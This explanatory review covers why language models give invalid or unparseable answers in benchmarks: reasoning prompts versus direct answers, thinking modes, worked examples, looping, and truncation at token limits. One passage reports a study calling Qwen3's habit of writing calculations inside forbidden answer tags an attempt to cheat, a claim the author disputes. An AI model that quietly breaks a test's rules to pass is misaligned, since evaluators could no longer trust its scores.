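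Tuning can also shrink the preference for one label style. Before tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 47.8% with numbers and 14.5% with Roman numerals. After tuning, it scored 48.8% and 44.8%. Lim and Lim made ten comparisons, five with worked examples in the prompt and five without. Tuning improved average accuracy in nine of the ten but narrowed the spread between label styles in only five.

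### Does size explain the base rate?

Within one family of models, size can greatly affect how often replies follow the format. The three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters gave an allowed letter in at most 14% of replies, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so in 85%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also found that smaller models broke the required format more often in a test of simple addition.

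The Llama models show the opposite. The versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave an allowed letter in about 90% of replies, while the versions with 8 and 70 billion did so in 15% and 32%. The two smaller models are from release 3.2 and the two larger ones from 3.1, so they differ in training as well as size. Across the three releases of Mistral 7B that Lim and Lim tested, which are all the same size, the share of replies with an allowed letter rose from 25% to 34% and then 69%. In the medical test, the two smallest models also had fewer invalid replies on average than either of the larger tuned models.

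Hariprasad proposes that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 rarely missed the label because their developers had tuned them on many kinds of instructions, while Phi-3 Mini and Mistral had narrower training. This is plausible, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't establish it. Phi-3 Mini also fits the explanation poorly, since by Hariprasad's summary its developers used three tuning methods, including training on human feedback, and it had the best result on PubMedQA.

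Large models can also miss labels at high rates. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind published medical reviews and asked 284 questions about what the reviews had concluded. The final answer field had to contain one of five labels, such as "higher", "no difference" or "insufficient data", and nothing else. Eight models met this requirement in less than 60% of replies, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters) and Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion per token). Llama 3.3 70B gave a valid label every time.

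The prompt asked for a rationale and told the models to think step by step, so these rates are not base rates for direct answers. They show that large size does not guarantee a valid label, and they suggest that further training can make a model worse at following the required format. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.0 70B both reached at least 60%, but HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and OpenBioLLM 70B, the medical models built on them, did not. OpenBioLLM 8B never gave a valid label.

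Long inputs may also contribute, since some questions came with more than 15,000 tokens of source text. Polzak and colleagues found that most of the weakest models scored higher when given only the abstracts. The 70-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 gained 24.8 points. They interpreted this as difficulty with long texts, and failure to follow the format may have been part of that difficulty.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one statement follows from another. One item reads, "You may take the train. Therefore, you may also not take the train." Most people would accept this inference, but it is invalid in standard formal logic. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct answered "undetermined" on up to 95% of items of some types. This is another apparent counterexample, but the problem is different from missing the label.

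"Undetermined" was one of the three answers the prompt allowed, so these replies were valid, but they could never be correct because the reference answers were all yes or no. The paper's text does not specify which prompt produced the 95%, but the direct prompt is more likely. On the 120 items where formal logic and everyday judgment disagree, OLMo answered "undetermined" 44% of the time with the direct prompt and 20% with a chain-of-thought prompt. A program that recognised only "yes" and "no" would have counted these cautious answers as format failures.

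### Calculations inside the answer tags

A model may also reason when the prompt forbids it. Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the prompt included one or more of these words, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. It was told to output only the new total, inside a pair of answer tags.

Format errors were generally low, at around 10% of replies, but Qwen3 8B made many more. It often put no text outside the tags, as the prompt required, but wrote the whole calculation inside them, for example "39 + 51 = 90" instead of just 90. Other Qwen3 models did the same when each turn named two words instead of one.

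Sinha and colleagues describe this as the model trying to cheat, but a simpler explanation is that the models needed the extra tokens. None of the models they tested without written working, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, could reliably look up two numbers and add them to the total in one turn. The format errors almost disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which a model writes its reasoning in a separate passage before the answer.

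An extraction rule that took the number after the last equals sign would return 90 and count the reply as valid. That would be a mistake in this experiment, which tested what the models could do without writing out their working. The lenient rule would be fairer in an ordinary benchmark. Asking for no reasoning doesn't guarantee that the replies contain none, and some of the invalid replies in a direct-answer baseline may contain reasoning where the answer should be.

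### What a worked example in the prompt can do

In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 200 multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. Every reply had to contain the area of law, an explanation and the letter of the chosen option. The set-ups varied the layout of the reply, the order of letter and explanation, and whether the prompt included a worked example. Because they all asked for an explanation, these figures, like those for the medical reviews, do not provide a no-reasoning baseline.

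Before the models were trained on any exam questions, the parser found no answer letter in an average of 42.7% of Llama 2's replies and 30.5% of Llama 3's, even though it had extra patterns for replies that departed from the layout. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the set-up. Llama 3's median was only 6%, so a minority of set-ups with very high failure rates produced most of its failures.

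Including one worked example in the prompt made parsing failures much rarer for both models. The three most accurate set-ups for each model all included an example. Without one, failures were least common when the prompt asked for JSON, a data format with named fields, perhaps because its fixed structure gives the model less freedom in what to write next.

Some of the failures came from a model that gave its explanation first and repeated one sentence until it reached the token limit. Fernandes and colleagues note that such repetition did not cause a failure when the answer letter came first.

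Lim and Lim's results with three worked examples were less encouraging. The average share of replies with an allowed letter rose from 51.2% to 58.2%, but the change was not statistically significant. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 16% to 71%. Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed at 14%, Phi-3 mini stayed near zero, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 85% to 74%.

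Examples therefore seem to help some models a great deal, as they did StableLM in the geometric-figure test, and others not at all. This makes a direct prompt with examples an unfair baseline for a reasoning prompt without them, because some of the difference in valid responses would come from the examples.

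## Instruction-following tests with and without reasoning

Researchers can separate the effect of reasoning from a model's base rate of failures by giving the model the same instructions with and without a request to reason. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models this way on two instruction-following benchmarks. Nearly all the models broke more instructions when they reasoned first. The increase was not always largest in the small models, and its cause is still uncertain. Their later conference version covers more than 20 models.

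### Two benchmarks and two prompts

The first benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words or a ban on commas. The constraints fall into 25 types. Li and colleagues report the share of constraints satisfied and allow small deviations such as formatting marks around the text. This score is closer to a valid-response rate than to an accuracy, because IFEval does not test whether a reply is true or useful.

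ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with constraints that build on each other. A constraint may apply only if a condition holds or only after an earlier step. Programs check some of the benchmark's more than 5,300 scoring questions, and a language model judges the rest. If a reply fails one constraint, any constraints that depend on it also count as failed.

The reasoning prompt told the models to think step by step about the constraints, writing their thinking after "THINK:" and their answer after "ANSWER:". Li and colleagues say they scored only the answer. This matters because models rarely follow such constraints in their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) applied separate instructions to the reasoning and the main response, and models followed 15.6% of those for the reasoning and 57.3% of those for the main response.

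One of Li and colleagues' printed examples doesn't fit their description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a haiku in Italian about a yacht, without commas and with at least four n's. The haiku met all three constraints, but the example lists the comma rule as broken because the reasoning contained commas. If the program had checked the whole reply, the English reasoning should also have broken the Italian-only rule, but that rule is listed as satisfied. If such mix-ups were common, the scoring would account for part of the measured loss.

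A missing marker could have a similar effect. The reasoning prompt requires a layout that the direct prompt does not. If a model left out "ANSWER:", the program would have had no answer to check, or one mixed with reasoning. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened or how they handled it, so the published scores do not show how much of the loss came from answers the program could not find.

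### Scores on IFEval

The table gives the IFEval scores, in percent, of 11 models. The last two columns show the change relative to the original score and the change in the number of broken constraints.

| Model | Parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change in points | Relative change in score | Change in broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 49.0 | 40.7 | −8.3 | −17% | +16% |
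| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 35.9 | 31.6 | −4.3 | −12% | +7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 70.4 | 61.9 | −8.5 | −12% | +29% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 63.6 | 57.7 | −5.9 | −9% | +16% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 75.2 | 59.0 | −16.2 | −22% | +65% |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 53.0 | 56.4 | +3.4 | +6% | −7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 85.6 | 77.3 | −8.3 | −10% | +58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 85.2 | 84.3 | −0.9 | −1% | +6% |
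| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not public | 86.9 | 79.5 | −7.4 | −9% | +56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not public | 86.5 | 79.5 | −7.0 | −8% | +52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not public | 90.6 | 90.2 | −0.4 | 0% | +4% |

Only Mixtral improved with reasoning. IFEval has 834 constraints, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss of 0.4 points is about three constraints and could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues also tested two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1. The two models lost 3.1 and 5.8 points. They are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning without being asked, so both prompts probably produced reasoning.

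### Do small models lose more?

The five small models in the table lost 8.6 points on average and the other six lost 3.4, which partly supports the idea that reasoning mainly harms small models. But individual losses don't closely follow model size. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 70B both lost 8.3 points. Llama 3 8B lost about twice as much as either, and without it the small models' average loss would be 6.8 points, slightly less than either Claude 3.5 model lost.

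With reasoning, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 70B both lost 8.3 points. That is 17% of the 1B model's score and 10% of the 70B model's, because small models start lower. Errors increased proportionally more in the 70B model, which broke 22.7% of constraints with reasoning and 14.4% without, an increase of more than half. The 1B model went from 51.0% to 59.3%, an increase of about a sixth. Someone repairing bad replies by hand would notice the change more with the larger model.

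The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On ComplexBench, Llama 3.2 1B lost 10 points (36.0% to 26.0%), and Llama 3.1 70B lost 6.6. Llama 3 8B, which had lost the most on IFEval, lost only 0.9. The reasoning prompt was the same, so if this model had often left out the answer marker, its score should have fallen on both benchmarks. Its small loss on ComplexBench is some evidence against missing markers as the main cause of its IFEval loss, although the language model that judges part of ComplexBench may penalize a missing marker less than a program would.

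### Thinking switched on and off

Users can switch the thinking mode of models like Qwen3 on or off without changing the model or the written instructions, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval with thinking on and off on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. The models mark off their thinking automatically, and Senthil Kumar removed it before scoring.

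The effects were much smaller. The share of prompts with every constraint satisfied fell by 3.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, 2.4 for the 4-billion, 1.3 for the 8-billion and 0.6 for the 14-billion version. The loss shrank with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version lost 2.2 points. Three of the four Hunyuan models, including the smallest at 1.8 billion parameters, gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points, and the fourth did not change.

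Qwen3 8B lost 1.6 points when scored by constraint instead of by whole prompt, while Qwen2.5 7B had lost 5.9 with the reasoning prompt. The comparison is rough because the models come from different generations and Senthil Kumar scored more strictly, but it suggests that the extra wording and layout of the reasoning prompt caused some of the losses that Li and colleagues measured.

The average changes are small because gains on some prompts largely offset losses on others. Switching on thinking changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, on 10% to 20% of prompts for Qwen3 and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan. For Qwen3 1.7B, results improved on 8.3% of prompts and got worse on 11.8%.

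### Where reasoning helped and where it hurt

Li and colleagues reviewed all 541 IFEval samples and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench by hand, and sorted the cases where reasoning made a difference into four patterns.

In the first, reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole reply in quotation marks. In one example, the model had to repeat the request and then name a fashion company in double angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the repetition when it answered directly but included it when it reasoned.

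In the second, reasoning helped with exact wording, especially where the instruction went against habit. A cover letter had to end with a given phrase and phone number. The direct reply broke this rule by adding a full stop. When the model reasoned first, its reasoning included the point that nothing could follow the number, and the letter ended without a full stop.

In the third pattern, the model planned the content and neglected a simple limit, such as a word count or a ban on capital letters. One prompt for a hotel advertisement banned commas and told the model to repeat the request. After reasoning, the model copied one more sentence of the request than it had in its direct reply, and that sentence contained a comma.

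In the fourth, the model broke a constraint by adding seemingly helpful text, such as an explanation, a translation, or a comment after a quotation that was supposed to stand alone.

Li and colleagues do not count how often each of these patterns occurred. Senthil Kumar compared pass rates for each of the 25 constraint types, and some results conflict with the patterns. Thinking did not consistently change how often Qwen3 produced valid JSON, which Li and colleagues say reasoning helps with. It consistently lowered pass rates for enclosing the reply in quotation marks and for ending with an exact phrase, both of which they also list as improved by reasoning.

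Senthil Kumar puts nine constraint types on which performance got worse into a "Precision" group. They include writing only in capitals, avoiding commas and answering in a given language, and a single wrong character or word can break most of them. Five others, such as reaching a word count or using a letter a given number of times, form a "Planning" group. With thinking on, Qwen3's pass rate fell by 8.5 points on the Precision group and rose by 5.3 points on the Planning group.

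These Qwen3 figures are not an independent test, because Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints by how Qwen3 had done on them. The Hunyuan results are better evidence because the groups were already fixed. All four models got worse at exact form, by 5.3 to 9.6 points, and better at planning, by 10.6 to 20.1 points.

Reasoning can help far more when following the instruction is itself a hard problem. *LogicIF* (2025) asks models to carry out instructions with complex logic on an input. Thinking raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 43.9% to 69.7% and Qwen3 32B's from 8.9% to 30.5%.

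### What this means for a one-letter answer

A request to reply with one letter and nothing else is mostly a constraint on exact form. Writing "B" takes no planning, but adding a full stop or half-sentence breaks the rule. Given the results above, reasoning should make such a request harder to follow, even when it makes the model more likely to choose the correct letter.

The helpful patterns could still apply. A model that reminds itself to give only the letter may leave out an introduction it would otherwise have written, just as Claude left out the full stop after the phone number. The harmful patterns would lead to replies like "B, because the other options ignore the second premise", or to a conclusion in prose with no letter at all. A lenient extraction rule can recover the answer from the first kind of reply but not from the second.

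One IFEval constraint type resembles a label request because the model has to choose from a fixed set of responses. Thinking made almost no difference to Qwen3's results on this constraint. This is reassuring for models with a thinking mode, but it is weaker evidence about older small models that have to separate the reasoning from the answer because a prompt tells them to.

Answer length is another reason for caution in applying these results to labels. Qwen3's answers to IFEval prompts were typically 150 to 180 words long, so a stray comma could easily appear in them. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on exact form shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. Longer answers seem to explain much of that loss, although this comparison leaves out the cases in which thinking changed the length most. For a one-letter answer, the risk is that the model writes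 more than the letter.

### Attention to the constraints

Li and colleagues suggest that models break more constraints after reasoning because the constraints receive less attention. Attention is a set of numerical weights. Before the model writes each token, every layer assigns weights to all earlier tokens, and these determine how much each token contributes to the layer's output. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads, and the weights in each head add up to 1.

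The measure, which they call constraint attention, takes four steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out the words in the prompt that state constraints, such as "no commas", and a program finds the corresponding tokens.
2. The model replies to the prompt twice, once directly and once with reasoning first.
3. For each token of the answer, Li and colleagues average the weights on the constraint tokens over all heads in a layer. They then average over the whole answer, leaving out the reasoning.
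4. They subtract the average with reasoning from the average without it.

If C is the set of constraint tokens, A is the set of steps at which the model writes the answer, and a(l, t, j) is the average weight that layer l gives to token j at step t, then the average for one run is

β(l) = sum of a(l, t, j) over all t in A and j in C, divided by |A| × |C|

and the drop is

Δβ = β without reasoning − β with reasoning

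Li and colleagues plot this drop in constraint attention for two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and describe the results in the text without giving numbers. Attention fell in most cases. The average drop was larger where reasoning had lowered the score than where reasoning had raised it, mainly in the early and middle layers. They conclude that low constraint attention predicts failures caused by reasoning.

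We should expect some drop even if the model treats the constraints exactly as before, because the attention weights must add up to 1 and reasoning spreads them over many more tokens. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly, each prompt token gets a weight of 1% at the start of a direct answer. After 300 tokens of reasoning, each gets 0.25%, a drop of three quarters caused only by the longer text.

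The reasoning may also repeat the constraint. A model that has just written "I must avoid commas" can attend to those words instead of the original instruction. Because the measure counts only attention to tokens in the prompt, it would then record a loss of attention even though the model was still attending to the constraint.

The larger drop in attention in failed cases does not prove that diluted attention causes the failures either, since some prompts may be hard in a way that both lowers attention and leads to broken constraints. If diluted attention were the main cause, longer reasoning should also do more harm, but Li and colleagues found almost no relation between reasoning length and the change in score. The correlations on IFEval ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across the models.

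Senthil Kumar tested for causes inside Qwen3, using constraints on exact form that the model satisfied with thinking off and broke with thinking on. The experiment copied internal values from the successful run into the failed one, one component in one layer at a time, and had the model rewrite the whole reply. All the values came from the stage when the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything. In 52% of 156 cases, at least one of these substitutions made the model satisfy the constraint.

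If the substitutions worked as intended, some of these failures depend on how the model processes the prompt in thinking mode, and distraction by the reasoning text cannot fully explain them. But each case had 56 to 80 chances to succeed, depending on model size. A substitution may also have worked by switching the model out of thinking mode.

### Four attempted repairs

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the lost points. One added worked examples to the reasoning prompt, four for IFEval and three for ComplexBench. Another had the model review its reasoning and answer in a second pass and revise the answer if necessary. A third asked the model beforehand whether reasoning would help, and the fourth left that decision to a separately trained classifier. These are some of the IFEval scores in percent:

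| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | With examples | With review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Mixtral | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
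| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |

With the examples added, the three small Llama models lost between 22 and 28 points on top of what they had already lost from reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter version lost almost 33. Li and colleagues describe the method as giving "only modest improvements" and blame the small number of examples and possible bias in how they chose them. Having too few examples might explain a small gain, but it is unlikely to explain a loss this large.

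The layout of the prompt may have contributed, because it puts the examples between the instruction and the request to answer "the given instruction". A model that has just read the instructions in the examples may respond to one of those instead. This can't be the whole explanation, because on ComplexBench the examples barely affected Llama 3 8B's score and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 6.6 points.

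In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, prompts containing eight worked examples. The model repeated some of these examples in its replies to 5.9% of questions in AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, and 16.4% of those in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. When asked whether jujutsu requires all limbs, it answered a series of example questions and ended with "true". An extraction rule that takes the last answer would count that "true" as a valid response, although it answers a different question.

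The second pass helped most models on IFEval. Qwen2.5 7B rose to 74.3%, well above its score without reasoning. But the two smallest instruction-tuned models lost about 5 points each, and most models got worse on ComplexBench. Li and colleagues suspect that weak models are poor at criticizing their own work. The review prompt also asks for three labeled fields, which small models may fail to fill in correctly.

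When the models chose whether to reason, three Llama models scored exactly the same as when they always reasoned, which suggests that they almost always chose to reason. Mixtral fell to 33.1%, far below its scores both with and without reasoning. Poor choices alone would explain this only if it picked the worse option very consistently. The prompt required a reply of only "YES" or "NO", so perhaps Mixtral often failed to give a readable decision.

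Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 7B as the classifier for each model, using half of the prompts, and measured its effect on the other half. The classifier raised the IFEval score of every model in the table except Mixtral, and Llama 3 8B gained 10.7 points.

Of the 13 models with published scores for this method, ten still did slightly worse than they had without reasoning, although the two sets of scores do not cover exactly the same prompts. The classifier's validation accuracy of 75% to 92% is hard to interpret, because a classifier that never selected reasoning would be right 90% of the time if reasoning helped on 10% of prompts.

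Li and colleagues trained the classifier to predict whether reasoning improves compliance with constraints, so using it could lower accuracy on a benchmark with right and wrong answers. When a model can solve a question only by reasoning, the classifier might select a direct reply that is correctly formatted but wrong.

### Endless tags in Llama 3.2 1B

Nguyen and colleagues tested Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method that adds a heavy format requirement to the reasoning. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the important facts. It then writes its reasoning and answer, putting the same tags around each fact it uses.

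Large models handled the tagged format well and were usually more accurate with it. One of them gave no answer to 7.7% of the AQUA questions with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, but answered every question when it used tags.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B without worked examples. They used PuzzleTrivial, which contains familiar logic puzzles with a detail changed to make the answer simple. In one, the solver must work out how many pairs of lions there will be after 13 months, but the original pair is permanently infertile.

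In 90% of its replies, the model got stuck repeating itself. It wrote the same two phrases, "constant" and "change in speed", inside one pair of numbered tags after another, increasing the number each time. Each tag was correct on its own, but the list continued until the reply reached the token limit. The published scores on this dataset are all consistent with a total of 80 puzzles, so this probably happened in about 72 replies.

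Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model failed because it couldn't keep track of the structure, not because it lacked reasoning ability. The first claim is convincing, since the tags continue long after they stop referring to anything in the puzzle. The second does not follow, because a reply of repeated tags contains no reasoning to assess, and the same model solved only 11.2% of these puzzles in a separate test.

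They also cite earlier measurements in which Llama 3.2 1B failed to follow instructions 69% of the time and Qwen2.5 1.5B 54%, compared with 22% and 17% for versions with about 70 billion parameters. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that larger reasoning models also looped less than smaller ones from the same family. But ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models barely looped in those tests, even at 1.5 billion parameters, so small size alone doesn't make a model repeat itself. The numbered tags probably made a loop more likely, because they can always continue with the next number.

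## Replies cut off before the answer

Llama 3.2 1B kept writing tags until its reply reached the token limit. Long reasoning can also reach the limit before the model has written its answer.

### Two small models that rarely finish

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. The benchmark has 1,440 problems of twelve types. In one type, the model reads a list of premises, rules and preferences, then labels each of several claims as justified, overruled or undecided. The answer had to be in a tagged region, and replies could be up to 65,536 tokens long (very roughly 50,000 words).

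The table gives results in percent for five Qwen3.5 models with thinking mode off and on. The last column counts only replies that contained an answer region.

| Parameters | Thinking | Truncated | With answer region | Solved, all replies | Solved, replies with answer region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | off | 4.7 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 billion | on | 99.2 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 billion | off | 1.7 | 83.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
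| 2 billion | on | 82.6 | 28.7 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 billion | off | 0.1 | 99.7 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | on | 8.3 | 92.2 | 22.4 | 24.3 |
| 9 billion | off | 0.4 | 99.8 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| 9 billion | on | 1.2 | 95.7 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| 27 billion | off | 0.1 | 99.9 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 27 billion | on | 0.6 | 98.6 | 39.3 | 39.9 |

With thinking on, the two smallest models almost always reached the length limit, while the 27-billion-parameter model hardly ever did. Much of their output was probably repetition, since smaller reasoning models have looped more than larger ones in other tests. The settings already penalized tokens that had appeared before, to discourage repetition.

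Deveci and colleagues conclude that these two models scored near zero both because they performed poorly on the problems and because they had severe trouble producing an answer. The results with thinking off support the first explanation: about 84% of replies had an answer region, yet the 0.8-billion-parameter model solved no problems and the 2-billion-parameter model solved only 5. With thinking on, the 2-billion-parameter model solved 15, even though most of its replies had no answer. Even if it had answered every question and been right 3.6% of the time, it would have been far behind the 4-billion-parameter model.

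Excluding replies without an answer region changed the score by less than a point for most of the other models, so Deveci and colleagues conclude that missing answers do not explain the benchmark's main findings. They use strict accuracy as the official score because they consider giving a valid answer part of the task.

Even these figures may overstate the smallest model's performance. It reached the limit in 99.2% of replies, but 32.4% had an answer region, so at least 31.6% must have had both. It may have opened the answer region and kept writing until the limit, or written the tags while reasoning. Either way, the contents were almost useless. On the problems about the status of claims, the model averaged 12 out of 100 points in partial credit with thinking off, and none with thinking on. An answer region is therefore a weak sign of a usable answer, and the true valid-response rate was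 probably below 32.4%.

### Why a better extraction rule cannot help

Suppose a model needs R tokens for its reasoning and then a tokens for its answer, under a limit of L tokens. The whole answer fits only if

R + a ≤ L

When the answer comes last, the valid-response rate can't be higher than the share of questions for which both the reasoning and the answer fit within the token limit. If the reasoning takes 3,000 tokens and the limit is 2,048, the answer will be missing whatever format the prompt asked for.

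An extraction rule cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote, and a more lenient rule can extract a letter from the unfinished reasoning instead. Suppose a reply breaks off at "Option B would follow if the second premise". A rule that accepts the last standalone letter returns B, although the reply had not reached an answer. The reply then counts as valid, and the evaluator no longer sees that it was unfinished.

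Sometimes a reply reaches the length limit after the model has stated a conclusion but while it is still checking it. A rule could extract that conclusion, but the model might have revised it if the reply had continued. To tell cut-off replies from finished ones, an evaluator needs to know why each reply ended. Most software for running models reports this, usually as a code that distinguishes a natural stop from a stop at the limit.

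### Mathematics with a limit of 2,048 tokens

Yang and Hou record why each reply ended and whether it had a readable answer before they judge whether the answer was right. These records stay fixed, so changing the scoring method later can't turn a missing answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

The tests covered three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, run through hosted services with thinking switched off. The models were told to give their reasoning first and then a line beginning "FINAL:". One test used 150 questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the other used 150 science questions from ARC-Challenge.

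On the MATH questions, 49 of 450 Qwen replies (10.9%) reached the 2,048-token limit without giving a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek replies (1.7%). The three Qwen models had 16, 16 and 17 of these failures. On ARC-Challenge, all 750 replies from the five models gave an answer.

The MATH prompt asked for a derivation, while the ARC-Challenge prompt asked for a concise justification and a letter, which probably made its replies shorter. The difference between the two tests therefore does not prove that mathematics itself causes truncation. A limit that is harmless on one benchmark can cut off replies before the answer on another, even for the same model.

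Yang and Hou then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, and all five truncated replies became complete. Under the mechanical scoring rule, three of the new answers were right and two were wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the higher limit did not change how many replies had an answer. Yang and Hou did not rerun the Qwen models on MATH with the higher limit, so it's unknown how many of the 49 missing answers would have appeared.

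Their attempt to correct the scoring shows why the two kinds of failure should be recorded separately. Under the mechanical rule, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points below Qwen on MATH at 2,048 tokens. Three language models then rechecked 24 Qwen answers and 70 DeepSeek answers that the rule had not accepted as correct. Counting the answers that all three models judged correct put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead.

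The recheck covered a much larger share of DeepSeek's failures than of Qwen's, mainly because many of Qwen's replies were truncated. Of the 77 Qwen replies that the rule had not accepted, 49 had reached the limit without an answer, compared with 5 of 75 for DeepSeek. The judges could accept a correct answer written in unusual notation, but these truncated replies contained no answer to judge. Yang and Hou therefore attribute the reversal to their selection and scoring procedure, and don't claim that DeepSeek is better.

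### Truncated, or finished but unreadable?

An overall count of invalid replies can combine very different problems. In *Hob-VL*, Wang, Anand and Narang (2026) asked models about images of labelled objects. Most questions joined ten statements, such as "Object A is blue", with AND, OR and NOT, and asked whether the whole condition was true. The others asked which object matched a description. Each model configuration received 14,000 prompts, and a reply had to be only "Yes", "No" or an object's label. The extraction rule did not search explanations for answers.

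These are the invalid replies for three of the nine configurations:

| Configuration | Invalid replies | Ended at the limit | Finished but unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-FlashX, thinking on | 827 | 826 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Flash, thinking off | 639 | 81 | 558 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, minimal thinking | 184 | 10 | 174 |

Nearly all of GLM's invalid replies were truncated, so only more tokens or shorter reasoning could have helped. Most of DeepSeek's and Gemini's invalid replies ended normally, and a more lenient rule might have recovered some of those answers.

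*ArgGYM* contains a similar contrast between small models. With thinking on, Gemma 4 E2B, a model of roughly 2 billion effective parameters, reached the limit in 0.1% of replies, but 20.9% had no answer region. It usually finished but often failed to put the answer where the prompt required it. A larger limit would barely have helped this model, whereas Qwen3.5 2B needed one.

Counting truncated replies also helps test explanations for a score. With thinking on, GLM scored 63.5% when the logical conditions were in symbols and 51.2% when the same conditions were in words. The prompts in words were about five times as long, and GLM gave invalid replies to 536 of them, or 8.9% of the 6,000 questions. Even if all 536 answers had been right, the score would have risen only to 60.1%, so truncation could explain only part of the gap.

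Truncation may also have hidden some of the benefit of thinking. On the conditions in words, GLM scored 50.4% with thinking off, and switching it on seemed to add less than a point. But among the valid replies with thinking on, accuracy was about 56%. The true gain is probably smaller than the difference between those two scores, because the model may have finished more often on easier questions.

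The scores by difficulty fit that suspicion. Wang and colleagues calculated how many of the ten statements a solver had to know to answer each question. On the conditions in words, GLM with thinking on scored 62.2% when three or four statements were enough and 44.9% when seven or more were needed. The second score is below chance, as Llama 2's scores were, so if the valid replies to those questions were no worse than guesses, at least about 10% of the replies were invalid.

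### The same models with thinking on and off

Comparing different models leaves open whether thinking or some other difference caused the invalid replies. An earlier study, Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, provides a closer comparison. They asked models whether claims containing numbers were true, given a passage of evidence, and ran three models with thinking both on and off. The table shows the share of invalid replies, in percent, with a prompt that contained no examples and with one that contained two:

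| Model | Off, no examples | On, no examples | On, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.00 | 6.98 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00 | 2.52 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 3.29 | 1.55 |

Switching thinking on raised the invalid rate in all three models. The number of replies differed between runs (DeepSeek gave 8,841 with thinking off and 6,837 with it on), but this can't explain an increase from no invalid replies to 477.

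Aarnes and Setty do not identify truncation as the cause, but one of their examples shows how it could happen. While checking a claim about 34,000 veterans, Qwen3 wrote nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning, mentioning that number 135 times and a conflicting figure (23,000) 198 times. A reply that long could easily reach a length limit. But a model can also finish its reply and break the required data format, and the totals don't separate these failures from truncated replies. The two examples in the prompt may have reduced truncation by showing a short rationale, or format errors by showing the correct format.

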